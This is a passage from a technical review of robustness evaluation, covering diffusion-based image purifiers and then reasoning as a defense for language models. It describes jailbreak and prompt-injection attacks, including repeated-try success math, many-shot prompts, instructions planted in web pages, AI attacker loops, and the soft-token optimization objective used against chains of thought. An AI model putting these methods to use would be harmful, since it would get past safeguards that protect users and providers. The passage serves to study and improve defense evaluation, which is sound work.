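Kassis and colleagues compared the corrected gradients with the old ones on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 attack steps and 10 samples per step. They purified each image ten times. Under the stricter criterion, an image counts as safe only if the classifier is right all ten times, while the other criterion requires only that the majority vote be right.

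| Purifier | Gradient | Right all ten times | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.8% | 72.3% |
| DiffPure | Exact, from DiffHammer's evaluation | 36.9% | – |
| DiffPure | Exact, corrected | 17.2% | 39.5% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.7% | 53.5% |
| GDMP | Exact, from DiffHammer's evaluation | 31.1% | – |
| GDMP | Exact, corrected | 7.0% | 16.8% |

The supposedly exact gradient from DiffHammer's evaluation did worse than BPDA, although one was used with PGD and the other with AutoAttack. A white-box attack that backpropagates through the whole defense can still be weak, so an evaluator should check the attack's gradients on a version of the defense small enough to differentiate in the ordinary way.

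The corrections matter less for a single purification. Kassis and colleagues stress that they reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.1%, from 62.1% in an earlier study. But Lee and Kim, Kang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues had already measured accuracies between 45% and 47%. The 17.2% in the table is much lower partly because the criterion is stricter.

Kassis and colleagues also prove that an attacker who averages exact gradients over many purifications is optimizing the whole purification process, and can steer it toward images that the classifier gets wrong. The denoiser is a neural network and has adversarial examples of its own. They therefore dispute the usual explanation of why diffusion purification should work, which is that the denoiser moves any image toward the distribution of natural images, so the attacker can only try to find a perturbation that survives purification.

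If so, attacks on diffusion purifiers shouldn't need special losses. With corrected gradients, DiffAttack's extra loss made no difference to DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the extra loss weakened the attack, leaving DiffPure with 42.2% accuracy, compared with 32.8% without it. The extra loss may have helped in 2023 mainly because the gradients were poor.

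MimicDiffusion shows how much omitting a gradient path from an attack can inflate measured robustness. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance gradients gets no useful information about the input. Its developers reported 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.8% by majority vote over 128 purifications, which is lower than DiffPure's accuracy with ten purifications.

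### Perturbations outside the norm bound

DiffBreak includes a second attack that isn't bound by the 8/255 limit. It changes neighboring pixels together, using small smoothing filters that it adjusts for each part of the image. The resulting changes vary slowly across the image, so DiffPure's noise masks them less easily than ordinary perturbations, which vary sharply from pixel to pixel.

The attack limits LPIPS instead of a norm. LPIPS measures how visually similar two images are by comparing the features a neural network computes for them. The limit is 0.05, which earlier studies had found small enough to keep changes hard to notice. Individual color values can change by more than 8/255 under this limit, so these results can't be added to the earlier table.

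On CIFAR-10, this low-frequency attack reduced accuracy to about 3% with DiffPure and less than 1% with GDMP, even when each prediction was a majority vote over 128 purifications. Kassis and colleagues measured only 0.8% for an adversarially trained classifier in their DiffPure experiments. DiffPure therefore doesn't protect against every inconspicuous change, but these results give no reason to prefer adversarial training.

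Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, used the same attack on a new kind of purifier. TARO adjusts the image repeatedly at test time. In each round, it denoises the image once after adding a lot of noise, which gives a coarse version $u_c$, and once after adding little noise, which gives a fine version $u_f$. It then moves the image toward

$$u_c + \gamma(u_f - u_c) .$$

The coarse version should contain less of the perturbation, and the fine version restores detail. The best setting against $\ell_\infty$ attacks was about $\gamma = 1.5$, which goes beyond the fine version.

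Under the low-frequency attack, DiffPure (with a newer diffusion model) and a simpler one-step denoiser both scored 0%, while TARO scored 90.1%. The test covered only 64 images in three trials. It also used a version of TARO with an extra model trained on adversarial perturbations, so that version was no longer independent of the attacks its developers had anticipated.

TARO's results within the norm bound suggest that the attack needs more work. In the main test, the version without the extra model had 88.3% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD, which approximated the gradient through TARO's loop with a single step. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full loop on 128 images, that version's robust accuracy fell to 71.1%. The version with the extra model kept 87.5%.

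Both figures may be too high, since Lee and Kim found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against randomized purifiers. In the same test, an older purifier called Score-Opt scored 74.2%. Li and colleagues had measured 13.3% for score-based optimization under a 200-step PGD attack, although on a larger classifier. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that attacks ignoring higher-order gradients can severely inflate the measured robustness of purifiers that optimize at test time. The next test of TARO should be a long PGD attack through its full loop.

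### Uneven evaluation in 2026

Some papers still test new purifiers with attacks that were weak against DiffPure. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 66.2% across three norms, but it uses BPDA with up to 200 steps, and more steps can't correct an approximate gradient that points in the wrong direction. *NADD* (2026) uses the stronger surrogate process, with 20 samples per gradient on 512 images.

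*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the web pages that AI agents view as images. Its attack backpropagates exactly through every denoising step, using checkpointing. To check whether the attack had run long enough, the paper extends it to 180 steps on 20 web-shop pages. One purifier's accuracy fell by a further 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack had made the second purifier look more robust than it was.

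The paper also raises the budget to 128/255, which is enough to turn any page plain gray, but accuracy was still 30% and 35%. Unless an agent could do that well by guessing, the attack missed some perturbations that would have worked.

Testing a new defense with a strong attack from an earlier paper isn't enough. Lee and Kim proposed their own purifier, which uses several rounds of purification and gradually changing noise. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) object in *Keep It Real* that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and didn't design one for the new purifier.

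### What robustness remains

DiffPure still seems to help after the re-evaluations, since an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Li and colleagues compared DiffPure with adversarial training and with their own purifier, ADBM, which uses a diffusion model retrained to turn noisy attacked images directly into clean ones. ADBM therefore no longer depends on noise to make attacked and clean images alike.

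| Defense | Clean images | $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | $\ell_1$ budget 12 | $\ell_2$ budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (best $\ell_\infty$ result) | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The adversarially trained model is far more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the only kind it was trained on, and the purifiers are more robust to the other two. This supports the claim that purification protects against attacks its developers didn't anticipate. But a developer who expected the other two kinds could have trained on them as well. The purifiers' figures are also more likely to fall, because their gradients are harder to compute.

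Most of DiffPure's computation seems to add no robustness. Li and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising. Robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 steps and 41.4% with one, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than two points. DiffPure's original sampler, however, lost accuracy on both clean and attacked images when it used five steps instead of 100.

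The remaining robustness may come more from the purifier's randomness than from its removal of the perturbation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reaches this conclusion from tests in which the attacker knows the purifier's random draws in advance.

Räber and colleagues found a different source of robustness in purifiers that compress and reconstruct the image without randomness. On ImageNet at 8/255, one such purifier had 8.6% robust accuracy in its plain setting and 21.2% when it generated realistic detail. They argue that the generated detail obscures the perturbation, and their tests didn't suggest gradient masking. DiffPure also generates detail, so some of its robustness could come from the same effect.

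DiffPure looks much stronger against black-box attacks. On SVHN, Li and colleagues measured its accuracy at 92.2% under Square, compared with 67.2% for the best adversarially trained model, and at 91.5% on attack images transferred from an undefended classifier, compared with 88.6%. They regard this as a practical advantage because real attackers often lack the model's weights.

Perturbations computed on an undefended classifier transfer poorly to purifiers. In their 2026 paper on shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues instead computed perturbations on a fast diffusion purifier and tested them on other purifiers placed in front of the same classifier. Though limited to 4/255, these perturbations succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. An attacker who can't see a private purifier may therefore do well by computing perturbations on a public one.

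## Accounting for randomness and repeated attempts

Random steps such as DiffPure's make each gradient noisy, which an attacker can overcome with more computation. They also make the outcome unpredictable, because a perturbation that fools one run may fail on the next. This unpredictability can provide real protection, but less against an attacker who can try again.

In diffusion purification, the random draws affect the result far more than a perturbation does. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that changing the draws caused about 170 times more variance in the purified image than changing the input by about as much as an attacker could.

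### Averaging over the random draws

The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), came from work on physical objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted to make objects that a classifier would get wrong from any viewpoint. Instead of attacking one view, they maximized the average over a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotations and changes of lighting:

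$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big],$$

while keeping the altered object visually close to the original. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern computed this way. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle only twice.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applies the same idea to randomized defenses. The attacker knows the distribution of the defense's random draws but not which draws it will make. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attacker can estimate it from $n$ runs:

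$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

The error in this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the computation grows in proportion to $n$. Suppose the average gradient for one color value is 1, and gradients from single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 10. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, which is right 54% of the time with one run, 62% with the average of 10 runs, 84% with 100 and 98% with 400. Taking more attack steps with fresh draws also averages out some of the noise, so an evaluator should increase both steps and samples until robust accuracy stops falling.

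*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* measures the effect on four purifiers, using 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The DDPM purifier adds fresh noise at every denoising step, and the DDIM purifier adds none.

| Purifier | One sample per step | Ten samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| GDMP | 53.1% | 41.0% |
| DDPM purifier | 60.3% | 47.3% |
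| DDIM purifier | 54.6% | 42.2% |

An evaluator who took one sample per step would have overstated every purifier's robust accuracy by at least 12 points. Averaging over samples takes more computation on larger images. A test with 200 steps and 20 samples on 1,024 ImageNet images took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

### Score-based purification

*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) proposed a purifier that adds random noise to the image and then removes it in a few steps with a network trained for denoising. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, eight times the attacker's budget of 8/255. The defense purifies the image ten times and averages the classifier's probabilities over the results. The paper reported 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of BPDA with 15 samples per step.

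Yoon and colleagues also tested a version without the noise. Its robust accuracy was 76.9% under BPDA but 47.6% under SPSA, the query attack that estimates a slope. A query attack should not beat a white-box attack by 29 points, so BPDA was evidently a poor approximation for this purifier. With the noise on, the order reversed, and robust accuracy was 70.0% under BPDA (with 40 steps) and 80.8% under SPSA. They took this as evidence that noise makes the defense more robust. But randomness also disrupts query attacks such as SPSA, so the noise may just have hidden how poor the BPDA approximation was.

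Croce and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can backpropagate through the denoising network and so doesn't need BPDA. They ran 10 steps of APGD with exact gradients and 200 samples per step, and robust accuracy fell to 33.7%.

The larger number of samples does not explain the whole drop. The two attacks used similar totals, 1,500 sampled gradients per image for Yoon and colleagues and 2,000 for Croce and colleagues. When Yoon and colleagues varied the number of samples per step in a 40-step BPDA attack, robust accuracy was 76.5% with one sample, 70.0% with 15 and 67.6% with 50. Averaging gradients removes random error but not systematic error, and BPDA's error was systematic. Evaluators should therefore check that each sampled gradient is correct, even if robust accuracy levels off as samples increase.

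### An attacker who knows the random draws

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* separates the effect of randomness from the effect of purification by giving the attacker the exact noise that the defense will use in the test. This makes the defense deterministic from the attacker's point of view, so the attacker doesn't need EOT. The table shows the results for the DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

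| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Only the noise added at the start | 45.4% |
| Only the noise added during denoising | 35.3% |
| All of it | 16.8% |

If the purifier worked mainly by drowning out the perturbation with the initial noise, it should have resisted even an attacker who knew all the random draws.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* cites the 16.8% as a result for diffusion models in general, alongside the re-evaluations of DiffPure. In the original paper, the figure is for a purifier that follows DiffPure's procedure with a smaller network. Under the same ordinary attack, DiffPure had 56.0% robust accuracy, compared with 47.3% for the smaller purifier. The ordinary attack was also fairly short. Running it with 200 steps and 20 samples per step reduced the smaller purifier's robust accuracy to 41.0%, so about six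 points of the apparent 30-point benefit from randomness were due to the attack being weak.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also reports its own test with fixed draws, in which a DDPM purifier's robust accuracy fell from 59.3% under EOT to 23.7%. It attributes the whole difference to gradient masking, arguing that EOT is a kind of transfer attack because it optimizes against the average of many runs while the test uses a single run.

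Hiding a defense's random choices from the attacker can provide real protection. Suppose a defense flips a coin for each query to choose between two classifiers. The first makes a mistake if the attacker raises the input by at least 0.5, and the second if the attacker lowers it by at least 0.5. An attacker who knows the result of the coin flip always succeeds, so robust accuracy is 0%. An attacker who doesn't know it can fool only one classifier at a time and succeeds half the time, however good the gradient. Hiding the result therefore adds 50 points of robust accuracy for a single query. In diffusion purification, nobody knows how much of the corresponding difference is real protection and how much would disappear under a better attack.

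An attacker can realistically know the random draws only if the seed leaks or the defender reuses it. The test shows how much protection the purification gives by itself on a given run, with 16.8% as an upper bound. It doesn't show that an attacker without the seed could find one perturbation that works on most runs.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* looks for perturbations that work across different sets of noise by averaging the gradient over 128 known sets. These perturbations raised the loss much less than ones computed for a single known set. The paper concludes that no single direction works for all sets of noise, but its attack took only one step and was tested on 128 images, so a longer search might find better perturbations.

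For some defenses, the randomness hardly matters. When Croce and colleagues fixed the random seed of contrastive reversal, the purifier that compares altered versions of an image, robust accuracy fell from 58.4% to 56.4%.

### Adding randomness on purpose

In *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) varied how much of the noise in each denoising step was fresh, from none, as in DDIM, to all. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose continuously with that share, and they concluded that more randomness makes the purifier more robust. But fresh noise also makes EOT's gradient estimate less accurate for the same number of samples, so measured accuracy could rise even if the purifier were no more robust. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to increase the number of samples along with the noise.

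*Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) combined randomness with voting. Its classifier processes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and pools predictions from its intermediate layers. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated this defense and found that the randomness and the pooling rule masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive techniques removed most of the reported robustness.

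In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that white-box defenses should avoid randomness where possible. They describe a problem in deployment that makes randomized defenses less secure than deterministic ones. They also present evidence that removing the randomness makes defenses easier to evaluate without weakening those that are truly robust. Repeated attempts are a danger to the coin-flip defense, for example, because it resists a single query 50% of the time but has only a 3% chance of resisting the same input five times in a row.

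A defender can reduce this danger by taking a majority vote over many runs, as randomized smoothing does to prove its robustness. A perturbation that fools 30% of single runs fools a majority of 11 runs only 8% of the time, but one that fools 70% of single runs fools a majority 92% of the time.

### Lucky attacks

Randomness can also mislead an evaluator about which attacks work. Even AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses accepts a perturbation after the classifier makes a single mistake, which may be luck. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* instead tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that succeeds most often. With this change, DiffPure's measured robust accuracy fell from 62.1% to 56.3%, and the DDPM purifier's from 57.8% to 46.9%.

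Chance can also make some jailbreak prompts look better than others. Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts once each, and every prompt has a 1% chance of working. About ten will succeed, even though they are no better than the others. The evaluator should sample several answers per prompt to select the best prompts, then measure the selected prompts' success rate on new answers.

### Retrying against a language model

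A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. For a reasoning model this includes the chain of thought, so the same prompt may lead to a refusal in one conversation and a harmful answer in the next. An attacker who can start again needs only one success. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

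$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

| Chance per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a defense cuts the success rate per try by a factor of ten, the attacker therefore needs about ten times as many tries. For a jailbreak, that may take a script only a few more minutes. For a prompt injection on a public web page, every visit by an AI agent is another try and requires no extra work from the attacker.

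The formula holds only if tries are independent and have the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance per try, 100 tries each will succeed on about 63% of requests. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, 100 tries each will succeed on only 1%. For a given average, differences between requests can only lower the result, so putting the average into the formula overestimates what simple repetition achieves.

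Other dependencies between attempts can make an attacker more or less successful than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal can improve the next prompt and may succeed more often. Within one conversation, an earlier refusal stays in the model's input and may make another refusal more likely. A provider may also block an account after repeated attempts. If the provider always selects the most probable token, resending the same prompt gives nearly the same answer, so the attacker has to change the wording.

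### The figure to report

A setting with a lower attack success rate per try can be less safe against an attacker who tries repeatedly. Suppose that with short reasoning, a model always complies with 2% of harmful requests and never with the rest. With long reasoning, it has a 1% chance of complying with each harmful request on each try. Longer reasoning halves the success rate per try, but an attacker with 100 independent tries per request succeeds on about 63% of requests instead of 2%.

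Anyone claiming robustness should therefore report the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds at least once within $k$ tries, for several values of $k$ up to the number a real attacker could make. The success rate per try is also useful. When comparing amounts of reasoning, the evaluator should give the attacker the same number of tries at each setting.

The evaluator can estimate this share from repeated answers to the same attack. If $c$ of $n$ independent answers for one target were successes, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, for $k$ up to $n$, is

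$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If an attack succeeds in 2 of 100 answers, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten tries is 19%. The evaluator computes this estimate for each target before averaging, to account for differences between targets. If the attacker changes the prompt after each failure, this estimate doesn't apply, and the evaluator has to run the whole sequence of tries.

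A result of no successes also needs to include the number of tries. If an attack on one target fails in all 100 tries, the true chance of success per try could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 tries would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Finally, the evaluator needs a baseline without an attack. The DDPM purifier misclassifies about 14% of clean images on a single run, so some clean images would be misclassified at least once in ten runs. Similarly, a language model may occasionally comply with a plainly worded harmful request. If the evaluator repeats that request as many times as the jailbreak, the results show how much of the jailbreak's success comes from repetition alone.

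## Evidence that more reasoning makes language models robust

The claim that longer reasoning makes language models harder to attack rests mainly on the January 2025 experiments of Zaremba and colleagues. In most of these experiments, they varied both how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and how much effort the attacker made. Comparing the attack success rates across these combinations shows how much more effort an attacker needs when the model reasons longer.

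### Tasks with clear rules and tasks without

Most of the tasks have unambiguous rules for whether an attack succeeded. In the arithmetic tasks, the model adds or multiplies two-digit numbers, or solves a problem from MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The prompt tells the model to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker can write anything except the closing marker. The attacker's goal is to make the model answer with 42, or with the correct answer plus one, or with seven times the correct answer.

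In the web task, the model gets a factual question and a web page that contains the answer. The attacker adds instructions to the page telling the model to output a particular word instead. Another task tests compliance with some unambiguous rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

The misuse requests are less clear-cut. They come from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. If someone asks for help with plagiarism and the model describes in general terms how people have plagiarized, graders may disagree about whether that counts as harmful help.

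The attacks on these tasks differ in what the attacker can increase and in whether the attack adapts to the model:

| Attack | What the attacker can increase | Adapts to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt: many examples of a model giving the answer the attacker wants | Length of the prompt | No |
| Instructions on a web page | Number of planted instructions | No |
| Published jailbreaks | Nothing | No |
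| AI attacker | Number of attempts, up to 25 | Yes |
| Soft tokens | Number of soft tokens, their size, and optimization steps | Yes |
| Human testers | Nothing | Yes |

The AI attacker is a smaller reasoning model. After each failure, it receives a description of the target's response and uses that description to plan its next attempt.

### Optimizing against sampled chains of thought

A soft token is a vector that replaces an ordinary token's embedding. The attacker can set its values freely, so it needn't match any word. Ordinary users can't submit soft tokens, so the attack isn't realistic, but an attacker with the model's weights can optimize them by gradient descent instead of swapping whole tokens.

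The answer also depends on a chain of thought that the model hasn't written yet. Zaremba and colleagues dealt with this as follows:

1. Divide the arithmetic problems into a training set and a test set.
2. Let the model solve the training problems with different amounts of reasoning, and save each chain of thought.
3. Adjust the soft tokens to make the saved chain of thought, followed by the attacker's answer, as probable as possible.
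4. Put the finished soft tokens into the test problems, let the model reason freely, and count how often it gives the attacker's answer.

If $x_i$ is a training problem, $c_i$ its saved chain of thought, $\tilde{y}_i$ the attacker's answer and $s$ the soft tokens, step 3 solves

$$\max_{s}\; \sum_i \Big[\log P(c_i \mid x_i, s) + \log P(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i, s, c_i)\Big].$$

The first term keeps the model's reasoning much as it was, and the second makes it give the attacker's answer when it finishes reasoning. Because the text of $c_i$ is fixed, the gradient is easy to compute. In one successful attack, the model solved the problem correctly, noted that it should ignore the marked text, and then answered 42.

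During optimization, the soft tokens grew to more than 1,000 times the size of ordinary embeddings, so Zaremba and colleagues also tested a restricted version that shrank them to the average size of an ordinary embedding every few steps.

### Results

On the arithmetic tasks, longer many-shot prompts succeeded more often, but for any given prompt length, the success rate tended toward zero as the model reasoned longer. The AI attacker's success rate on these tasks also fell. On the web task, the success rate reached zero in most settings.

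Attacks sometimes succeeded more often at first as the model reasoned a little more. When the attacker's goal was to make the model answer with seven times the correct result, the model had to solve the problem to comply, and with very little reasoning it often couldn't. A low success rate at the shortest reasoning setting may therefore reflect the model's inability to solve the problem rather than resistance to the attack.

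Longer reasoning also helped against soft tokens on nearly all tasks. The model did worst when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. But the attack's success rate rose quickly to nearly 100% as the number of unrestricted soft tokens increased, and attacks with enough restricted soft tokens were also quite effective at every amount of reasoning tested.

Results on the misuse requests were mixed. Zaremba and colleagues combined 60 requests with 35 published jailbreaks and scored the model on the most harmful 10% of its responses to each request. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Many-shot prompts succeeded less than 5% of the time. A simple rewording of the requests raised the success rate to as much as 25%, and longer reasoning gave no clear protection. At every level of inference compute, the AI attacker needed only a few attempts to succeed.

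Forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five compute levels, trying to make it produce erotic, illegal, extremist or self-harm content. They didn't know which level they were attacking. At each level they searched until they had 20 prompts that worked. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, so each level was tested with 80 prompts found at other levels.

| Compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
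|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Transferred attacks that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If every attempt at a given level were equally likely to succeed, these averages would imply a success rate of about 9% per attempt at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, that difference is about two standard errors, and the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

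The transfer test is slightly biased toward longer reasoning. The lowest reasoning level faced prompts that had beaten the four higher levels, while the highest faced prompts that had beaten the four lower ones. If it takes a better prompt to beat longer reasoning, the lowest level had the harder test. Still, both measures suggest that the highest level roughly halved the attacker's chance of success. In vision, by contrast, transferred attacks often suggested a large gain that disappeared when the attacker attacked the defense from scratch.

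Reusing prompts also saved attempts. At the highest reasoning level, an attacker needed about 23 attempts to find a new prompt that worked, while a prompt developed at another level worked about one time in five. An attacker who can practice on a model that reasons briefly may therefore need few queries to the model that reasons longest.

### What the study claims

Zaremba and colleagues name four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack:

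1. It can separate its input into parts, such as instructions and data.
2. A specification exists that defines what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
3. The model knows this specification.
4. It can apply the specification to particular cases, including unusual ones that an attacker has constructed.

They claim that inference compute helps with the fourth, and even there they don't claim a complete solution. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. More time to think can make the judge more reliable, but it doesn't close loopholes in the law.

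The arithmetic tasks satisfy the first three conditions by design, because markers show exactly which text to distrust and the prompt states the rule. A real prompt injection has no such markers, so the model may fail the first condition. The arithmetic results are evidence of how well a model follows a rule once it knows where the rule applies.

Zaremba and colleagues say that the two models can be broken and that stronger attacks than theirs may exist. They tested a limited set of tasks and a limited range of compute, and they leave open whether attack success would tend to zero in every setting. In the shorter summary, they add that their control over how long the model reasons is imperfect and that an attacker can interfere with it.

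### An audit with the checks from vision

The study is careful by the standards of early work on test-time defenses. It includes three adaptive attacks, one of which uses gradients. With unrestricted soft tokens, the attack succeeds almost every time, as a working attack should when its budget is unlimited. This makes the lower success rates under tighter limits more informative.

In the misuse tests, longer reasoning appeared to make the model more robust to published jailbreaks, but there was little sign of this benefit against the AI attacker's adaptive attacks, which started from the same kind of request. An evaluator who used only the published jailbreaks would have overestimated how much longer reasoning helps.

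Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading. The AI attacker usually began by removing the harmful intent from the request. The model then gave information that OpenAI's policies may allow, and the StrongREJECT grader counted this as a successful attack. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out real failures. Experts judged the human testers' results, and the testers still found 20 working prompts at every level. A better test would grade the AI attacker's results by the policies the model is supposed to follow.

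The attack on the web task is weaker. The attacker could plant more instructions, but Zaremba and colleagues left stronger ones to future work. In a more complex version where the model read several pages in sequence, raising the number of planted instructions from 1 to 256 barely increased the success rate. In vision, a larger budget that doesn't help the attacker is a warning sign that the attack may be flawed. Here, the reason may instead be that other messages came between the last page and the model's answer. Even so, a success rate near zero under this attack is weak evidence that the model would resist better-written instructions.

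Longer reasoning may also make the gradients less useful to the attacker. Suppose a saved chain of thought has 500 tokens and the attacker's answer has one. The objective then contains 501 log probabilities, and only one of them concerns the answer. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it is one in 5,001. Unless the attacker gives the answer more weight, it may have too little influence on the gradient to guide the attack. The attack could then fail more often as the reasoning gets longer, even if the model were no more robust.

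The saved chains of thought may also stop matching what the model writes under attack. With restricted soft tokens, the model's reasoning seemed confused and went back over the prompt several times, unlike the saved text. An attacker could sample new chains of thought during the optimization, much as an attacker in vision averages over new random draws. Zaremba and colleagues are less confident that the restricted attack is as strong as it could be.

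An attack should also be developed anew for each amount of reasoning. The human testers and the AI attacker did this, because they searched for attacks against the model at the level being tested. The many-shot prompts and the web instructions were the same at every level. The soft tokens were partly adapted, since the researchers trained them on chains of thought from several levels and then tested them at each one. A separate set optimized for the longest reasoning might have done better there.

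Outsiders can't repeat the most informative experiments on the same models, because the soft-token attack needs weights that OpenAI hasn't released and the rule-following test is internal. The re-evaluations of vision defenses were possible because other researchers could run the defenses and compute gradients through them. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains on smaller open language models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden from the attacker.

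### Later comparisons

The cleanest test of reasoning compares the same model with and without it. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 gives several such comparisons for prompt injection. The table shows attack success with and without extended thinking, which lets the model write a long chain of thought. The figures are for models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products.

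| Test | Attempts | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 | 70.0% / 87.5% | 10.0% / 17.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Computer use, adaptive attacker | 200 | 92.9% / 92.9% | 78.6% / 85.7% | 78.6% / 85.7% |
| Web browsing, adaptive attacker | 10 | 54.2% / 49.4% | 18.8% / 16.2% | 2.1% / 2.8% |
| Attacks known to work on several models | 100 | – | – | 21.7% / 14.8% |

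Extended thinking made the models more robust in coding. In the other tests the differences are small, and not all of them favor extended thinking. The computer-use percentages are consistent with a test of 14 goals, so the seven-point gap may be a single goal. The last test had 19 scenarios, so its result, which was unfavorable to extended thinking, is also uncertain.

Anthropic calls that result a departure from earlier Claude models, which it says extended thinking made more robust. But in its web-browsing figures, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were also less robust with extended thinking. In computer use, an attacker with a single attempt succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 41.8% of the time with extended thinking and 19.0% without it. Anthropic says it has no evidence of a systematic weakness in Opus 4.6 and is still investigating.

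Other researchers have found that reasoning clearly helps against adaptive attacks. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models with an attacker that adjusts its approach over a conversation. Attack success rates ranged from 42% to 100%. The same model was substantially more robust with its reasoning mode on than off, but model size had no systematic effect.

More recent models show a smaller effect in at least one test. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often a trained attacker model succeeded within ten attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. The rate fell only from 48.4% at low reasoning effort to 43.6% at high effort. The attacker was not retrained for each effort level.

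Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models multiple-choice questions and challenged their correct answers eight times in a row. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to majority opinion and suggestions of a wrong answer. Eight of the nine models scored significantly better for consistency than GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, on a measure that penalizes early mistakes most.

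The results are less favorable on plain average accuracy over the eight rounds. Seven models scored between 95% and 99%, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.9% and Claude 4.5 scored 86.3%. Li and colleagues used fixed challenges and acknowledge that an attacker who reacts to the model's answers might do better. They also didn't vary the amount of reasoning, and the newer models were trained differently from GPT-4o, so reasoning may not have caused the improvement.

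### How a chain of thought differs from a purifier

The failures in vision give reason to doubt reasoning as a defense only if a chain of thought resembles a purifier in relevant ways. One difference, which Zaremba and colleagues stress, is the effect on ordinary performance. DiffPure lowered a classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 97.0% to 92.5%, while reasoning usually improves a language model's answers.

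But high accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't show that a model is robust. Without DiffPure, the classifier got 97.0% of clean images right but none right under attack. Longer reasoning can also make ordinary answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models began to overthink easy problems at about 2,000 tokens and hard ones at about 8,000. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes models that reach a correct answer, keep reasoning and change it to a wrong one.

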